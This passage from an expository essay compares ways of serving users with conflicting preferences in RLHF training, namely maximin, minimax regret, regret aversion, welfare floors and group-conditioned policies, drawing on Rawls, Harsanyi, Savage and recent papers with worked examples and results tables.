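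A second theorem shows how this error affects the trained policy. The policy must serve type u worse than a policy trained for u alone, and the minimum gap is proportional to 1/λ², so it grows as the KL penalty weakens. Both results count against using a shared reward model, but they don't favour maximin over the average, since a utilitarian could learn a separate reward for each type and maximise their mean.

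To learn the separate rewards, MaxMin-RLHF needs to know which comparisons came from the same person, but not which type that person belongs to. The developer decides how many types to look for and starts with one rough reward model for each. An algorithm called expectation-maximisation then repeats two steps:

1. Assign each person to the reward model that makes that person's recorded choices most probable.
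2. Retrain each reward model on the choices of the people assigned to it.

This process repeats until the assignments stop changing. The developer then trains the policy on the maximin objective. At each step, the algorithm estimates every type's expected reward under the current policy and adjusts the policy to raise the lowest. When a different type has the lowest expected reward, training switches to that type.

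Chakraborty and colleagues first tried this on GPT-2, a small language model, with the film reviews described earlier. In the training data, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Standard RLHF produced reviews that were positive but long, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This is an improvement, but in an easy case, because the two preferences are compatible. The experiment shows that standard training can miss an answer that suits everyone, but it did not test what maximin does when helping one group means hurting another.

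The larger experiments used Tulu2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-4 simulated the human annotators in three pairs of groups, with instructions that gave each group its own preferences. With 60 training users drawn from two groups, the algorithm had sorted every user correctly after four rounds. A single shared reward model did much worse as the groups became unequal in size. In one pair, it predicted the smaller group's choices correctly 70.4% of the time when the groups were equal, but only 42% of the time when the other group was ten times as large, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

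The next table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answer over the original Tulu2-7B's. The ratios are the relative sizes of the two groups in the data for the shared reward model.

| Training method | Pair 1: larger / smaller group | Pair 2: larger / smaller group | Pair 3: larger / smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
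| Shared reward, 1:1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| Shared reward, 2:1 | 57.8 / 44.0 | 55.6 / 51.7 | 55.6 / 48.9 |
| Shared reward, 6:1 | 54.8 / 48.0 | 52.1 / 49.4 | 58.1 / 46.7 |
| Shared reward, 10:1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

At a ratio of 10:1, the smaller group in every pair would have been better off with the original model. MaxMin-RLHF beat the original model for all six groups, and the larger groups lost little or nothing. But its group rewards seem to come from evenly mixed users, so the 1:1 row is the fairest comparison. In that row, it leads by eight points for one group and by three points or less for the other five, on a test of only 50 prompts. The experiments also don't include a policy that maximises the average of the same separately learned rewards, which is the most important comparison for choosing between the rules. They therefore can't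 show how much of the improvement comes from maximin and how much from giving each group its own reward model.

One later experiment suggests that separate reward models help on their own. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) simulated 60 raters who wanted concise, detailed or technical answers. Separate reward models raised the accuracy of predicted choices from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-predicted groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. The study is small and did not train a policy. Its three groups were the same size, so it can't show what happens to a minority.

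### When the worst-off group is small

Developers often know least about the groups that most need protection. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of between 1% and 20% of the population. MaxMin-RLHF served smaller minorities worse, and came close to treating the two groups equally only when the minority made up about 20%.

MaxMin-RLHF learns each group's reward function from that group's comparisons alone, so it has little data for small groups. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. A group that supplies 1% of a dataset has a twentieth as many comparisons as one that supplies 20%, so its margin of error is about 4.5 times as wide. Maximin then directs training towards the reward function that the developer has measured least accurately.

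Mukherjee and colleagues propose using everyone's data to learn which features people care about, such as length or tone, and each group's own data only to estimate how much weight it puts on each feature. In a second film-review test, this raised the minority's average score from 0.59 to 0.69 when it was 1% of the population, and from 0.67 to 0.72 when it was 20%. A policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.81. On school mathematics problems, where the minority mostly wanted answers that teach by asking questions, the new method scored 0.29 against the original method's 0.14 when the minority was 5% of the population, but the original was slightly better at 15% and 20%.

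Maximin also needs extra data to identify the worst-off group. Mukherjee and colleagues calculate that the number of extra comparisons grows as 1/Δ⁴, where Δ measures how clearly the worst-off group differs from the next one. If Δ halves, a developer may need sixteen times as many extra comparisons. A mistake matters less when two groups are almost equally badly off, since helping either one is nearly as good. But in that case, small errors in the data can change whose preferences the model follows.

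### Large losses for tiny gains

The main objection to maximin is that it lets any gain to the worst-off outweigh any loss to everyone else, and better data would not answer it. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, first attacked maximin as a rule for personal decisions. In his example, a New Yorker must choose between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin requires staying in New York, however unlikely a crash is. Rawls could accept that example because he had limited the rule to exceptional choices.

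Harsanyi's cases about distribution are harder for Rawls to answer. In one, two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one of them. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the drug would give him a normal life. The other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. The difference principle favours the cancer patient, who is worse off. In another case, a society can spend its spare resources on advanced teaching for a gifted mathematician or on training that would bring a person with a severe learning disability some minor satisfaction. The difference principle again favours the smaller benefit, and Harsanyi points out that it would do so no matter how many other people had to give up their education to pay for the training.

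A chatbot could face the same choice. Suppose one response is worth 0.1 points to one user in a thousand and ten points to everybody else, while an alternative is worth 0.2 points to that user and one point to everybody else. Under maximin, the chatbot gives the alternative, so 999 people each lose nine points and one person gains a tenth of a point. The average and Nash welfare are both higher for the original response, and the family of functions ranks the alternative higher only when γ exceeds about 4. The priority view therefore avoids maximin's choice here unless it gives extreme weight to the worse off.

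Rawls argued that a choice between a tiny gain for one group and a huge loss for another would not come up in a just society with open competition, because the advantages of the better off generally help the worst off too. The users of a language model are not connected in this way. When the model adopts a style that one group likes, other groups benefit only if they like it too.

Maximin is also easy for an extreme group to capture. A group that dislikes every possible response will usually be the worst off, so the policy will follow its preferences however few members it has. A small group must claim very large losses to change the outcome under averaging, but under maximin it only has to convince the developer that it is the worst off. If the developer divides users into finer groups, even the smallest can have this power.

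Park and colleagues found a stranger result of the same kind. In their mathematical model, a chatbot has to guess a user's tastes on a list of yes-or-no points, and it can ask about some of them first. Whatever it guesses about the rest, some possible user wants the opposite on every one of them. No guess can raise the minimum reward, so as γ grows without limit, the best the chatbot can do is make that user as unlikely as possible. It does this by guessing the opposite of what the least likely user would want.

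The same research is more encouraging at less extreme values of γ. Park and colleagues used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi to calculate how many questions a system should ask about a person's tastes before guessing the rest. The best number was four when maximising the average, nine at γ = 5 and all ten at γ = 10. Giving more weight to people with unusual tastes meant asking more questions, which takes everyone some extra time.

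### Whether a chatbot is a basic institution

Rawls answered the antibiotic case by saying that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", a reply Harsanyi quotes in a postscript. He meant it to apply to a society's basic institutions, such as its constitution and main economic arrangements, which shape people's whole lives and can't easily be left. He did not mean it to guide how a doctor treats patients or how a university treats students.

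Harsanyi called this defence "singularly inept". The antibiotic case works just as well for a national health service dividing its budget between hundreds of thousands of patients. He also asked how many people it takes for one set of moral principles to give way to another. Rawls can reasonably answer that an institution is basic because of its power over people's lives, not because of how many people it involves. But a national health budget has that power, so the example still counts against him.

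A language model's policy resembles a basic institution in some ways. It is a general rule, fixed in advance, that applies to everyone who uses the model, and users have little say in it. If schools, employers and public offices all relied on the same model, a group it served badly would meet the same problem in each of them. But most people can try another model or tell this one what they want, and a bad answer about film reviews does not determine anyone's prospects. Developers also replace their models regularly, so the choice of policy is not final in the way Rawls's argument requires. A company that offers one chatbot among several therefore looks more like Rawls's example of a university than his example of a constitution.

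Even if a model were a basic institution, Rawls's theory would not necessarily protect the group that MaxMin-RLHF protects. He measured how well off people are by their rights, opportunities, income and wealth, not by how far they get what they prefer. The users who get the lowest reward from a chatbot could be rich people with unusual tastes in prose, while poorer users are happy with its answers. A developer who wanted to follow Rawls would need to know how the model affects the lives of disadvantaged people, which comparisons between responses don't record.

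The egalitarian case is much stronger when people depend on a model for something they need. If a benefits office dealt with claimants only through a chatbot, those it misunderstood could lose their income and would have nowhere else to go. The worst outcome would then be intolerable, as Rawls's argument requires. But Rawls also assumes that people care relatively little about gains beyond an acceptable minimum. His argument is therefore a strong reason to guarantee every claimant adequate service (a welfare floor), but a much weaker reason to keep improving the worst-off group's service beyond that point, however much worse service becomes for everyone else.

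## The case for limiting the greatest regret

Maximin gives priority to the group with the lowest reward, whatever the reason. A group's reward may be low because the model follows other people's tastes, or because the group is hard to please and would get little from any model. Suppose one group gets 2 points from a policy and could get at most 2.1 from any other, while a second group gets 5 and could get 10. The first group is worse off, but the second has the stronger complaint about the choice of policy, because a different policy would double its reward.

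Minimax regret addresses these complaints because it counts only what each group loses by sharing a model. In the previous section, the hard-to-please type C could make leximin choose response a, which it preferred by a hundredth of a point. C's regret is at most that hundredth of a point, so minimax regret still picks b. The rule also helps the persistent minority whose favourite response lost on all 1,000 prompts. Giving each type its favourite on half the prompts leaves both 500 points short of their best, and no other split would lower the largest regret.

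An egalitarian will object that minimax regret can protect people who are already doing well. Suppose one response gives type A 100 points and type B 1, while another gives A 97 and B 3. The first leaves B two points below its best and the second leaves A three points below its best, so the rule picks the first, and B gets only 1 point. A defender can answer that B's low reward is not the fault of this policy, since B could get at most 3 points. That answer is reasonable if B is merely hard to please, but much weaker if B's rewards are low because the developer trained the reference policy on little text in B's language. Regret depends only on the policies the developer can choose now, so it leaves out the harm from earlier neglect.

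### From uncertain states to groups of people

The rule began as advice for one person who must choose without knowing the circumstances. The statistician Abraham Wald had proposed judging a decision procedure by its worst possible result. Leonard Savage, also a statistician, reworked the idea in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951) by measuring each result against the best the person could have achieved in the same circumstances.

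| Crop | Harvest in a dry year | Harvest in a wet year | Worst harvest | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardy | 1 | 2 | 1 | 98 |
| Thirsty | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1 |

Maximin picks the hardy crop, which gives up 98 in a wet year to secure 1 in a dry one. Minimax regret picks the thirsty crop, but like maximin, it ignores probabilities. Harsanyi's New Yorker could take an excellent job only by flying to Chicago. Under minimax regret, the New Yorker would still stay at home if dying in a crash is a greater loss than missing the job.

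Savage also applied the rule to groups whose members agree on how good each outcome would be but disagree about how likely each one is. Using their own probabilities, each member works out how far a proposed decision falls short of the best one. The group then chooses the decision that keeps the largest shortfall for any member as small as possible. Types A and B disagree about the rewards instead, but the calculation is the same.

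Savage later turned against minimax rules, and in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972) he lists them among the ill-founded devices of frequentist statistics. *From Wald to Savage*, by Giocoli, recounts that economists instead took from him the theory that a rational person maximises expected utility using subjective probabilities. That is a good reason to doubt minimax regret as a rule for uncertain choices, but a weaker reason to doubt it as a rule for dividing losses between people. The farmer will experience only one of the two regrets, because the year will be either dry or wet, whereas types A and B both exist and each bears its loss.

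Moral philosophers have also built theories on individual complaints. T. M. Scanlon, a contractualist, judges a principle by the objections that individuals could raise to it, one person at a time, so many small objections don't add up to outweigh a serious one. Minimax regret has the same structure if the strength of an objection is the size of the person's loss. For Scanlon, though, an objection can also be stronger because of how badly off the person would be. Larry Temkin analyses inequality in terms of complaints, which he bases on how a person compares with others who are better off. Under response b, type B's complaint would then come from the gap between its 2 points and A's 8, not from the one point B loses by not getting c. Both theories support considering complaints one by one, but they don't settle whether regret is the right measure of a complaint.

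### Mixing responses

Always giving response b leaves type A with a regret of 2 and type B with a regret of 1. The model can do better with a lottery, a fixed probability distribution over responses. If it gives a one time in four and b otherwise, the expected rewards are

A: ¼ × 10 + ¾ × 8 = 8.5, a regret of 1.5;

B: ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 2 = 1.5, a regret of 1.5.

The largest regret falls from 2 to 1.5, and no other lottery over a, b and c makes it lower. The average reward also rises, from 6.8 to 7.1, although B loses half a point.

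In utilitarian terms, if the two types counted equally despite their different sizes, a and b would tie at 10 points each, with c at 7. Minimax regret chooses by this equally weighted sum, then uses the lottery to divide the loss evenly. In general, the rule works like an average whose weights depend on the conflict between the types instead of their sizes.

Without the KL penalty, a utilitarian never needs a lottery, because the average reward of a mixture can't exceed that of the best response in it. This is why a utilitarian was indifferent to Diamond's coin toss. Under minimax regret, the toss is better. In the earlier case of two types with one point each at stake, always choosing one type's favourite leaves the other with a regret of 1, while tossing a fair coin leaves both with 0.5.

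The figures are expected values, so type B still loses three points whenever the lottery picks a. Good and bad answers even out for someone who uses the model every day, but a person who asks one important question gets only one answer and may not find the odds reassuring.

### Regret over possible rewards

In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) minimise the regret that comes from errors in the learned reward, rather than from differences between people. The learned reward is only an estimate, so as training pushes the policy towards high scores, the scores can keep rising after the real quality of the answers has begun to fall. Wang and colleagues therefore consider every reward function within a chosen distance of the learned one, and look for the policy whose largest regret over those functions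 is smallest. Users may have different rewards, but the method averages them before it calculates any regret.

The running example shows the difference. The average rewards of a, b and c are 8.0, 6.8 and 3.8. Suppose the developer has estimated these averages and thinks that the errors in them add up to at most 2.4 points. If the model always gave a, the regret could be as large as 1.2, if the true average for b were 9.2. The best policy under Wang and colleagues' formula gives a three times in four and b otherwise, which reduces the largest regret to 0.9. These odds are the reverse of those that minimise the largest regret across types, and they leave B with a regret of 2.5. If the developer were certain of the averages, the policy would always give a, and B's regret would be 3.

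Wang and colleagues also compare their method with one that maximises the worst-case reward, which applies maximin to possible reward functions rather than to people. In the example, that method would give a and b equally often, even though the estimates favour a, because it protects against an error in whichever response is most likely. Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned reward at least ranks the responses correctly, minimising regret never yields a lower true reward than maximising the worst-case reward.

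The experiments used a language model with half a billion parameters. One reward model supplied the training signal, and a separate, stronger one stood in for the true reward. The best regret-based method raised the stronger model's score by 1.43 at its peak. GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that treats the learned reward as accurate, reached 1.27, and the worst-case method reached only 0.79. These results show that guarding against the worst case can waste a lot of useful information. The experiments did not involve groups of people, so they are not evidence about how to treat types A and B.

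### Finding the types and sharing the losses

Chidambaram and colleagues do minimise regret across people. Their method has to find the types first, because it starts with records of who chose what and no information about which annotators belong together. Like MaxMin-RLHF, it uses expectation-maximisation, but it doesn't assign each annotator to a single type. It calculates a probability of belonging to each:

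γ(i, k) = η(k) · P(i's choices | policy k) / Σ_l η(l) · P(i's choices | policy l).

Here η(k) is the estimated share of annotators of type k, and γ(i, k) is the probability that annotator i is of that type. Suppose there are two types of equal size and an annotator has made three choices. If the policy for the first type gives those choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, their product is 0.336. If the policy for the second type gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, the product is 0.1. The probability that the annotator belongs to the first type is then about 77%.

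The algorithm next uses DPO to train a policy for each type on everyone's choices, weighting each person's choices by the estimated probability that they belong to that type. It then updates its estimate of each type's share of the population and repeats the process. One comparison between two responses from each person is not in general enough to reveal the types, but one choice among three responses is enough under a simple model of rewards and with enough people.

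The result is one policy π_k per type, and the remaining task is to combine them. Because DPO encodes rewards in the ratio between a trained policy and the reference policy, the regret of type k under a shared policy π can be written without a reward model:

Regret(k) = λ E_{π_k}[ log( π_k / π_ref ) ] − λ E_π[ log( π_k / π_ref ) ].

The first expectation is over responses from the type's own policy, and the second is over responses from the shared one. The term Z(x) cancels because both use the same prompts. Minimising the largest regret exactly requires constant generation of text and access to every type's policy, so Chidambaram and colleagues use a lighter procedure:

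1. Give every type the same weight.
2. Train the shared policy by DPO on a few batches of data, in which each annotator counts according to the weights of the types they probably belong to.
3. Calculate each type's regret and give types with larger regrets more weight.
4. Repeat the last two steps.

A variant that needs less compute mixes the types' existing policies in calculated, fixed proportions instead of training a new policy. In the running example, A's own policy always gives a and B's always gives c. The best mixture gives a two times in three and c otherwise, which leaves both types with a regret of 2. The variant can't lower the regret to 1.5, because b is a compromise, neither type's favourite, and so appears in neither policy.

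Chidambaram and colleagues tested the lighter procedure on Mistral 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. For one test they simulated 1,500 training users from opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, with 32 questions each. For another they invented three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and had all three choose between phrases such as "act wild and crazy". The table gives the largest regret among the types the algorithm found.

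| Shared policy | Opinion polls | Personalities |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret, lighter procedure | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| One DPO policy trained on everyone | 3.18 | 4.14 |
| Equal mixture of the types' policies | 3.54 | 6.26 |

Compared with ordinary DPO, the procedure cut the largest regret by 46% in one test and 17% in the other. In the polls, one type had a regret of 1.73 and the other three had none. Ignoring the KL penalty, the largest regret could have been lower, because mixing in a little of the worst-served type's own policy would reduce its regret while keeping the others' well below 1.73. Either the penalty outweighed the benefit of that change, or the lighter procedure did not reach the best policy.

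The regrets are also calculated for types the algorithm finds, not for the groups that generated the data. It used four types even in the personality test, which had only three personalities. On the polls, the most suitable of the four separate policies predicted the choices of British users, the smallest group at 15% of users, 71.0% of the time, compared with 68.1% for ordinary DPO. But ordinary DPO was slightly more accurate for Indonesia and Mexico. The experiments don't compare minimax regret with maximin, or with an average over the same types. They show that a developer can train a real model for this objective, but not that users would find the result fairer.

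### When the menu changes

Regret depends on what a group could have had, so it can change when a new response becomes available, even if the model never gives it. Suppose the model could also give a response d, worth 0 to type A and 9 to type B. B's best possible reward rises from 3 to 9, so its regret under each old response rises by 6.

| Response | Regret of A | Regret of B without d | Largest without d | Regret of B with d | Largest with d |
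|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| b | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| c | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| d | 10 | – | – | 0 | 10 |

Among single responses, adding d moves the choice from b to c, although nobody's reward for b or c has changed. If lotteries are allowed, the best policy gives b two-thirds of the time and d one-third, so d is used. But if d were worth −100 to A, the best policy would always give c, and d would change the outcome without ever being given. Adding d does not change the choice under the average or maximin, because a still has the highest average and c still has the highest minimum.

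Many economists regard this as a defect. They argue that if b is better than c, the availability of another option should not make c better than b. A defender can reply that complaints depend on the alternatives. A diner who can't eat meat has little reason to complain about a plain salad if the kitchen can make nothing better, but good reason if it can. On this view, learning about d shows that B was giving up more than anyone had realised.

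The reply is convincing for the diner because the kitchen could make another dish without spoiling anyone else's dinner. It is less convincing for d, which B could have only if the one shared model gave A nothing. B has no obvious right to such a response, yet adding d changes the choice from b to c, so every type A user loses four points and every type B user gains one. Menu dependence is therefore acceptable when the alternative is something a group could reasonably ask for. A developer could build this into the rule by measuring regret only against responses that give every type at least one point. This would exclude both a and d, and b would win with or without d, but someone would have to choose the threshold.

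A language model's options include, in principle, every possible text, but in practice only those the developer's training can find. Chidambaram and colleagues measure each group's regret against the policy they trained for that group, which the KL penalty keeps close to the reference policy. If the reference policy rarely produces what a group wants, or the group supplied little data, the policy trained for that group will be poor and its measured regret will be too small. A developer could therefore lower the largest measured regret by making less effort to discover what a neglected group would like.

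### Between the average and the largest regret

Minimax regret ignores the size of each group. Suppose one user in a thousand would gain ten points from a response that would make each of the other 999 lose one point. If the rule has to pick a single response, it picks that one, and if it can use a lottery, it still gives that response ten times in eleven. Under maximin, a group that is badly off under every policy can dictate the outcome. Minimax regret prevents this, but it lets a tiny group dictate the outcome if it has a lot at stake or merely claims to.

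A rule from economics avoids this all-or-nothing choice. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2026), in *Leave No One Undermined*, study a policymaker who knows that a programme helps some people and harms others but cannot treat the groups differently, perhaps for legal reasons. A developer who doesn't know a user's type has much the same problem. Kitagawa and colleagues propose minimising the average of a power of regret, which for user types is

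Σ_u p(u) · Regret(u)^α, with α at least 1.

At α = 1, this rule is the same as maximising average reward. A higher α expresses what is called regret aversion, which gives large losses more than proportional weight, and as α grows without limit the rule approaches minimax regret. The exponent is similar to γ in the previous section, but it applies to what people lose instead of what they have. For types A and B, the best lottery always mixes a and b.

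| α | Probability of b | Regret of A | Regret of B | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| No limit (minimax regret) | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Kitagawa and colleagues apply the rule to a German mentoring programme for disadvantaged teenagers. In a trial, mentoring improved the job prospects of teenagers from the poorest backgrounds but worsened those of teenagers who were somewhat better off, perhaps because it replaced help from their families. The average effect was positive, so a policymaker who maximises the average would mentor everyone. The better-off group would then have a regret of 0.22 and the poorest group would have none. At α = 2, the best policy mentors 88% of teenagers, with regrets of 0.19 for the better-off group and 0.08 for the poorest. At α = 3, it mentors 82%, with regrets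 of 0.18 and 0.12.

The change makes regret more equal, but it takes some helpful mentoring away from the poorest teenagers, who started with less. Someone who worries mainly about disadvantage would therefore think it a mistake. This is the egalitarian's objection again, but with more at stake than a preference for one style of answer.

The intermediate rule favours small groups less strongly, because it still counts population shares. For the one user in a thousand with ten points at stake, the best lottery at α = 2 gives that user's favourite response about 9% of the time, compared with half the time at α = 3. Kitagawa and colleagues concentrate on α = 2 because squared regret makes the estimation tractable, but that doesn't show it is the fairest value. Regret aversion also increases the incentive to exaggerate, because at α = 2 a group that doubles the loss it reports makes that loss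 count four times as much.

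## The case for guaranteed minimums or more than one policy

Giving priority to the worse off and counting large regrets more heavily both protect a group by changing how much its gains or losses matter. A developer could instead set a minimum level of welfare for every group and choose the policy with the highest average among those that meet it.

The running example shows the downside of this. Type A makes up 80% of users and type B 20%, and the model can mix responses a, b and c.

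| Minimum for B | Best policy | Reward for A | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | a | 10 | 8.0 |
| 1 | a and b equally often | 9 | 7.4 |
| 2 | b | 8 | 6.8 |
| 2.5 | b and c equally often | 6 | 5.3 |
| 3 | c | 4 | 3.8 |

Each of the first two points guaranteed to type B lowers the average reward by 0.6, and the third lowers it by 3. A developer who thinks response a neglects type B can weigh these losses and guarantee only 2 points, whereas maximin always guarantees 3.

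### Floors as constraints

A real model answers too many prompts for anyone to draw up such a table. Wojtowicz and colleagues found a way to do the same calculation in four steps for a model that repeatedly chooses between two options, provided that people's utilities have a simple form.

1. Describe each option by a list of numbers, its features. Person n's utility for an option is a weighted sum of its features, and the list θₙ holds that person's weights.
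2. For each question z, let d_z be the features of the first option minus those of the second. Then θₙ · d_z, the sum of the products of matching entries, is how much person n prefers the first option.
3. Let q_z be the probability that the model picks the first option. Compared with a model that tosses a coin, person n gains (q_z − ½)(θₙ · d_z).
4. Average this over all the questions the model will face. Since θₙ is the same in every question, it can come outside the average:

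welfare of n = θₙ · ψ, where ψ = E[ (q_z − ½) d_z ].

The list ψ is the model's impact vector. These few numbers are enough to calculate the model's effect on each person, even if the model has billions of parameters. The average welfare of the population and the welfare of any group are also weighted sums of the entries of ψ. A floor for person n is the condition θₙ · ψ ≥ bₙ, where bₙ is the guaranteed minimum. The achievable impact vectors form a solid shape with flat sides, and each floor cuts a piece off it along a plane. Finding the best remaining point is a linear programme, which standard software solves easily.

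Suppose Ann and Bob share a model that faces two questions equally often. In one, the first option is shorter, and in the other, the first option contains a joke. Ann's weights on brevity and humour are (1, −2) and Bob's are (1, 3). Always giving the short answer and always telling the joke maximises average welfare, with ψ = (¼, ¼). Bob's welfare is then 1 and Ann's is −¼, so she would do better with a coin toss. If the developer gives Ann a floor of zero, the best policy still always gives the short answer but tells the joke only three times in four. Ann's welfare rises to 0, Bob's falls to 0.625, and the average falls from 0.375 to about 0.31.

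The floor has the same effect as giving Ann extra weight. In the plain average, Ann and Bob each have a weight of 0.5. If Ann's weight were 0.75, the harm the joke does her would cancel Bob's enjoyment of it, since 0.75 × 2 = 0.5 × 3, and telling it three times in four would be among the best policies. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the best policy under any set of floors also maximises a weighted sum of utilities. Each person's weight in that sum is wₙ + ηₙ, where wₙ is the original weight and ηₙ is the extra weight, which is zero for anyone already above their floor. The extra weight also determines how much the guarantee lowers the average. Ann's extra weight is 0.25, so raising her floor by a small amount lowers the average by 0.25 times that amount. In the running example, a minimum between 0 and 2 raises type B's weight from 0.2 to 0.8, the same as type A's, and a minimum between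 2 and 3 raises it to 3.2.

Maximin is a special case of guaranteed minimums. If the developer sets everyone's floor at the highest level that all can reach together, only the maximin policies remain, and the rule picks the one with the highest average reward. So when a type C gets nothing from any response, this rule chooses a, whereas leximin chooses c.

A floor needs a zero point, which comparisons do not supply. Wojtowicz and colleagues set zero at the welfare each person would get from a model that chose by coin toss, so a floor of zero means that nobody does worse than that. They also suggest letting each person lose no more than a fixed share of what they would gain from the model that is best for them. Neither condition changes if someone's utilities all double, so nobody can get more protection just by reporting stronger feelings about everything.

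Floors can also be added to ordinary preference training. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, use two sets of comparisons, one from the population the model is meant to serve and one from a protected group. They look for the policy that maximises

E[r_population] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[r_protected] ≥ J_min,

where J_min is the protected group's minimum. The solution has the same form as in standard RLHF, except that r_population + η · r_protected takes the place of the single reward. A developer who knew η could therefore use existing training methods unchanged.

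### What floors cost in practice

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested their method on four sets of human choices. The largest test used Community Alignment, which records people's preferences between language model responses. They summarised each response by 15 features and estimated separate weights for 2,387 annotators. They calculated each annotator's welfare under several policies: the one with the highest average, the one that ordinary RLHF would produce, a lottery over the annotators' favourite policies, and policies with floors at three levels.

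Without floors, some annotators did worse than they would have with a coin toss, even under the policy with the highest average, which harms people whose preferences oppose those of most others. Floors kept everyone at or above the guaranteed level but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it further. Most of that drop came from the few annotators whose floors were binding. Removing any one of them from the data would have made everyone else better off.

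Floors for individuals share a weakness with maximin, because one unusual person can hold back everybody else. Suppose 999 users want the same things and one user wants exactly the opposite on every question, so that user loses as much as each of the others gains. If everyone has a floor of zero, the model can do no better than choose at random, and the 999 gain nothing. If each person may lose up to 5% of their best possible gain, the 999 can have only 5% of theirs. Floors for groups are safer because they protect a group's average, which one member can't change much.

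Some of what makes people look unusual in such data may also be estimation error. Each annotator made 57 comparisons on average, which is few for estimating 15 weights. When Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated each annotator's effect on every other annotator from two random halves of the data, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.39. In a dataset on kidney allocation, with about 480 choices per person, the correlation was 0.90. A developer with little data on each user could easily lower average welfare to protect someone from a harm that does not exist.

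The other datasets covered charitable food deliveries and trolley problems, which ask whom to save in an accident. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about which features were good but disagreed about how much they mattered. In the trolley and language model data, they often disagreed about whether a feature was good or bad. This second kind of disagreement leaves some people worse off than a coin toss would. All these results were calculated from estimated utilities. Nobody trained a language model with floors or asked the annotators whether they preferred the outcome.

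### Different answers for different groups

A floor limits the damage when one policy has to serve people who disagree, but a model that can tell them apart may be able to avoid the damage by responding to them differently. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) illustrate this in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* with two equally common types of people, who each get one point from their own favourite response and nothing from the other's. Any fixed lottery between the two responses averages ½, as in the earlier coin-toss case, while a policy that gives each type its favourite averages 1.

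In the running example, giving a to type A and c to type B raises the average to 8.6. It also gives type B its highest possible reward and leaves neither type with any regret. This policy is best by average reward, maximin and minimax regret, so the developer no longer has to choose between those criteria.

Chatbots with user accounts often have some of the information this requires, such as custom instructions, settings and memories of earlier conversations. But the groups overlap. One user might be over 60, a parent and a coffee expert, and those groups may want different things. Training a separate policy for every combination quickly becomes impossible, since 20 groups can produce more than a million combinations, most with hardly any data.

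Brodkey and colleagues instead train one policy that depends on which groups a user belongs to. For each group, the algorithm keeps a lottery over responses and a weight. When a user arrives, it combines the lotteries of all the groups that include that user, in proportion to their weights, and asks the user for one comparison. It then shifts each of those groups' lotteries towards the response the user chose, and increases a group's weight if its lottery did better than the combination. The final policy averages the policies from every round of training.

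The algorithm compares what each group gets with the best fixed lottery for that group alone. With enough data, no group would on average prefer any fixed lottery to what the policy gives its members. The data needed grows only slowly with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to a group's size. A group's distortion is the value of its own best lottery divided by the value of what the policy gives it. If people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model and rewards lie between 0 and 1, this ratio is eventually at most 1.31 at a precision β of 2, and at most 2.07 at β = 4. No algorithm can guarantee a lower limit if the available information doesn't help predict people's tastes, but the limit approaches 1 when a group's members share a favourite response.

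Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They defined six overlapping groups: everyone together, and groups based on age, expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The algorithm received one simulated comparison from each person in the training data, and other people's ratings served as the true rewards. The table shows the distortion of the worst-served group, averaged over many runs. It also covers a second study, in which a language model played people of different ages and backgrounds and rated six explanations of why the sky is blue.

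| Method | Coffee ratings | Simulated ratings of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Policy conditioned on groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same algorithm, one lottery for everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning, one lottery for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance of each option, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Nash learning is designed to find the lottery that is hardest to beat in comparisons. A distortion of 1.28 means the worst-served group got about 78% of what its own best lottery would have given it, while 1.08 means about 93%. The same algorithm scored 1.25 without the groups, so most of the improvement comes from treating groups differently. In the coffee study, however, choosing a coffee at random scored 1.12. Training a single lottery for everyone raised average welfare but left the worst-served group worse off than no training. Conditioning on groups did only slightly better than chance for that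 group. In the other study, random choice did much worse, partly because two of the six answers were false.

These are small choices among fixed options, and the researchers picked the coffee groups after seeing some of the data. Like regret, the measure is relative, so a group can have a distortion of 1 and still be badly served, which would count as a failure only under a guaranteed minimum.

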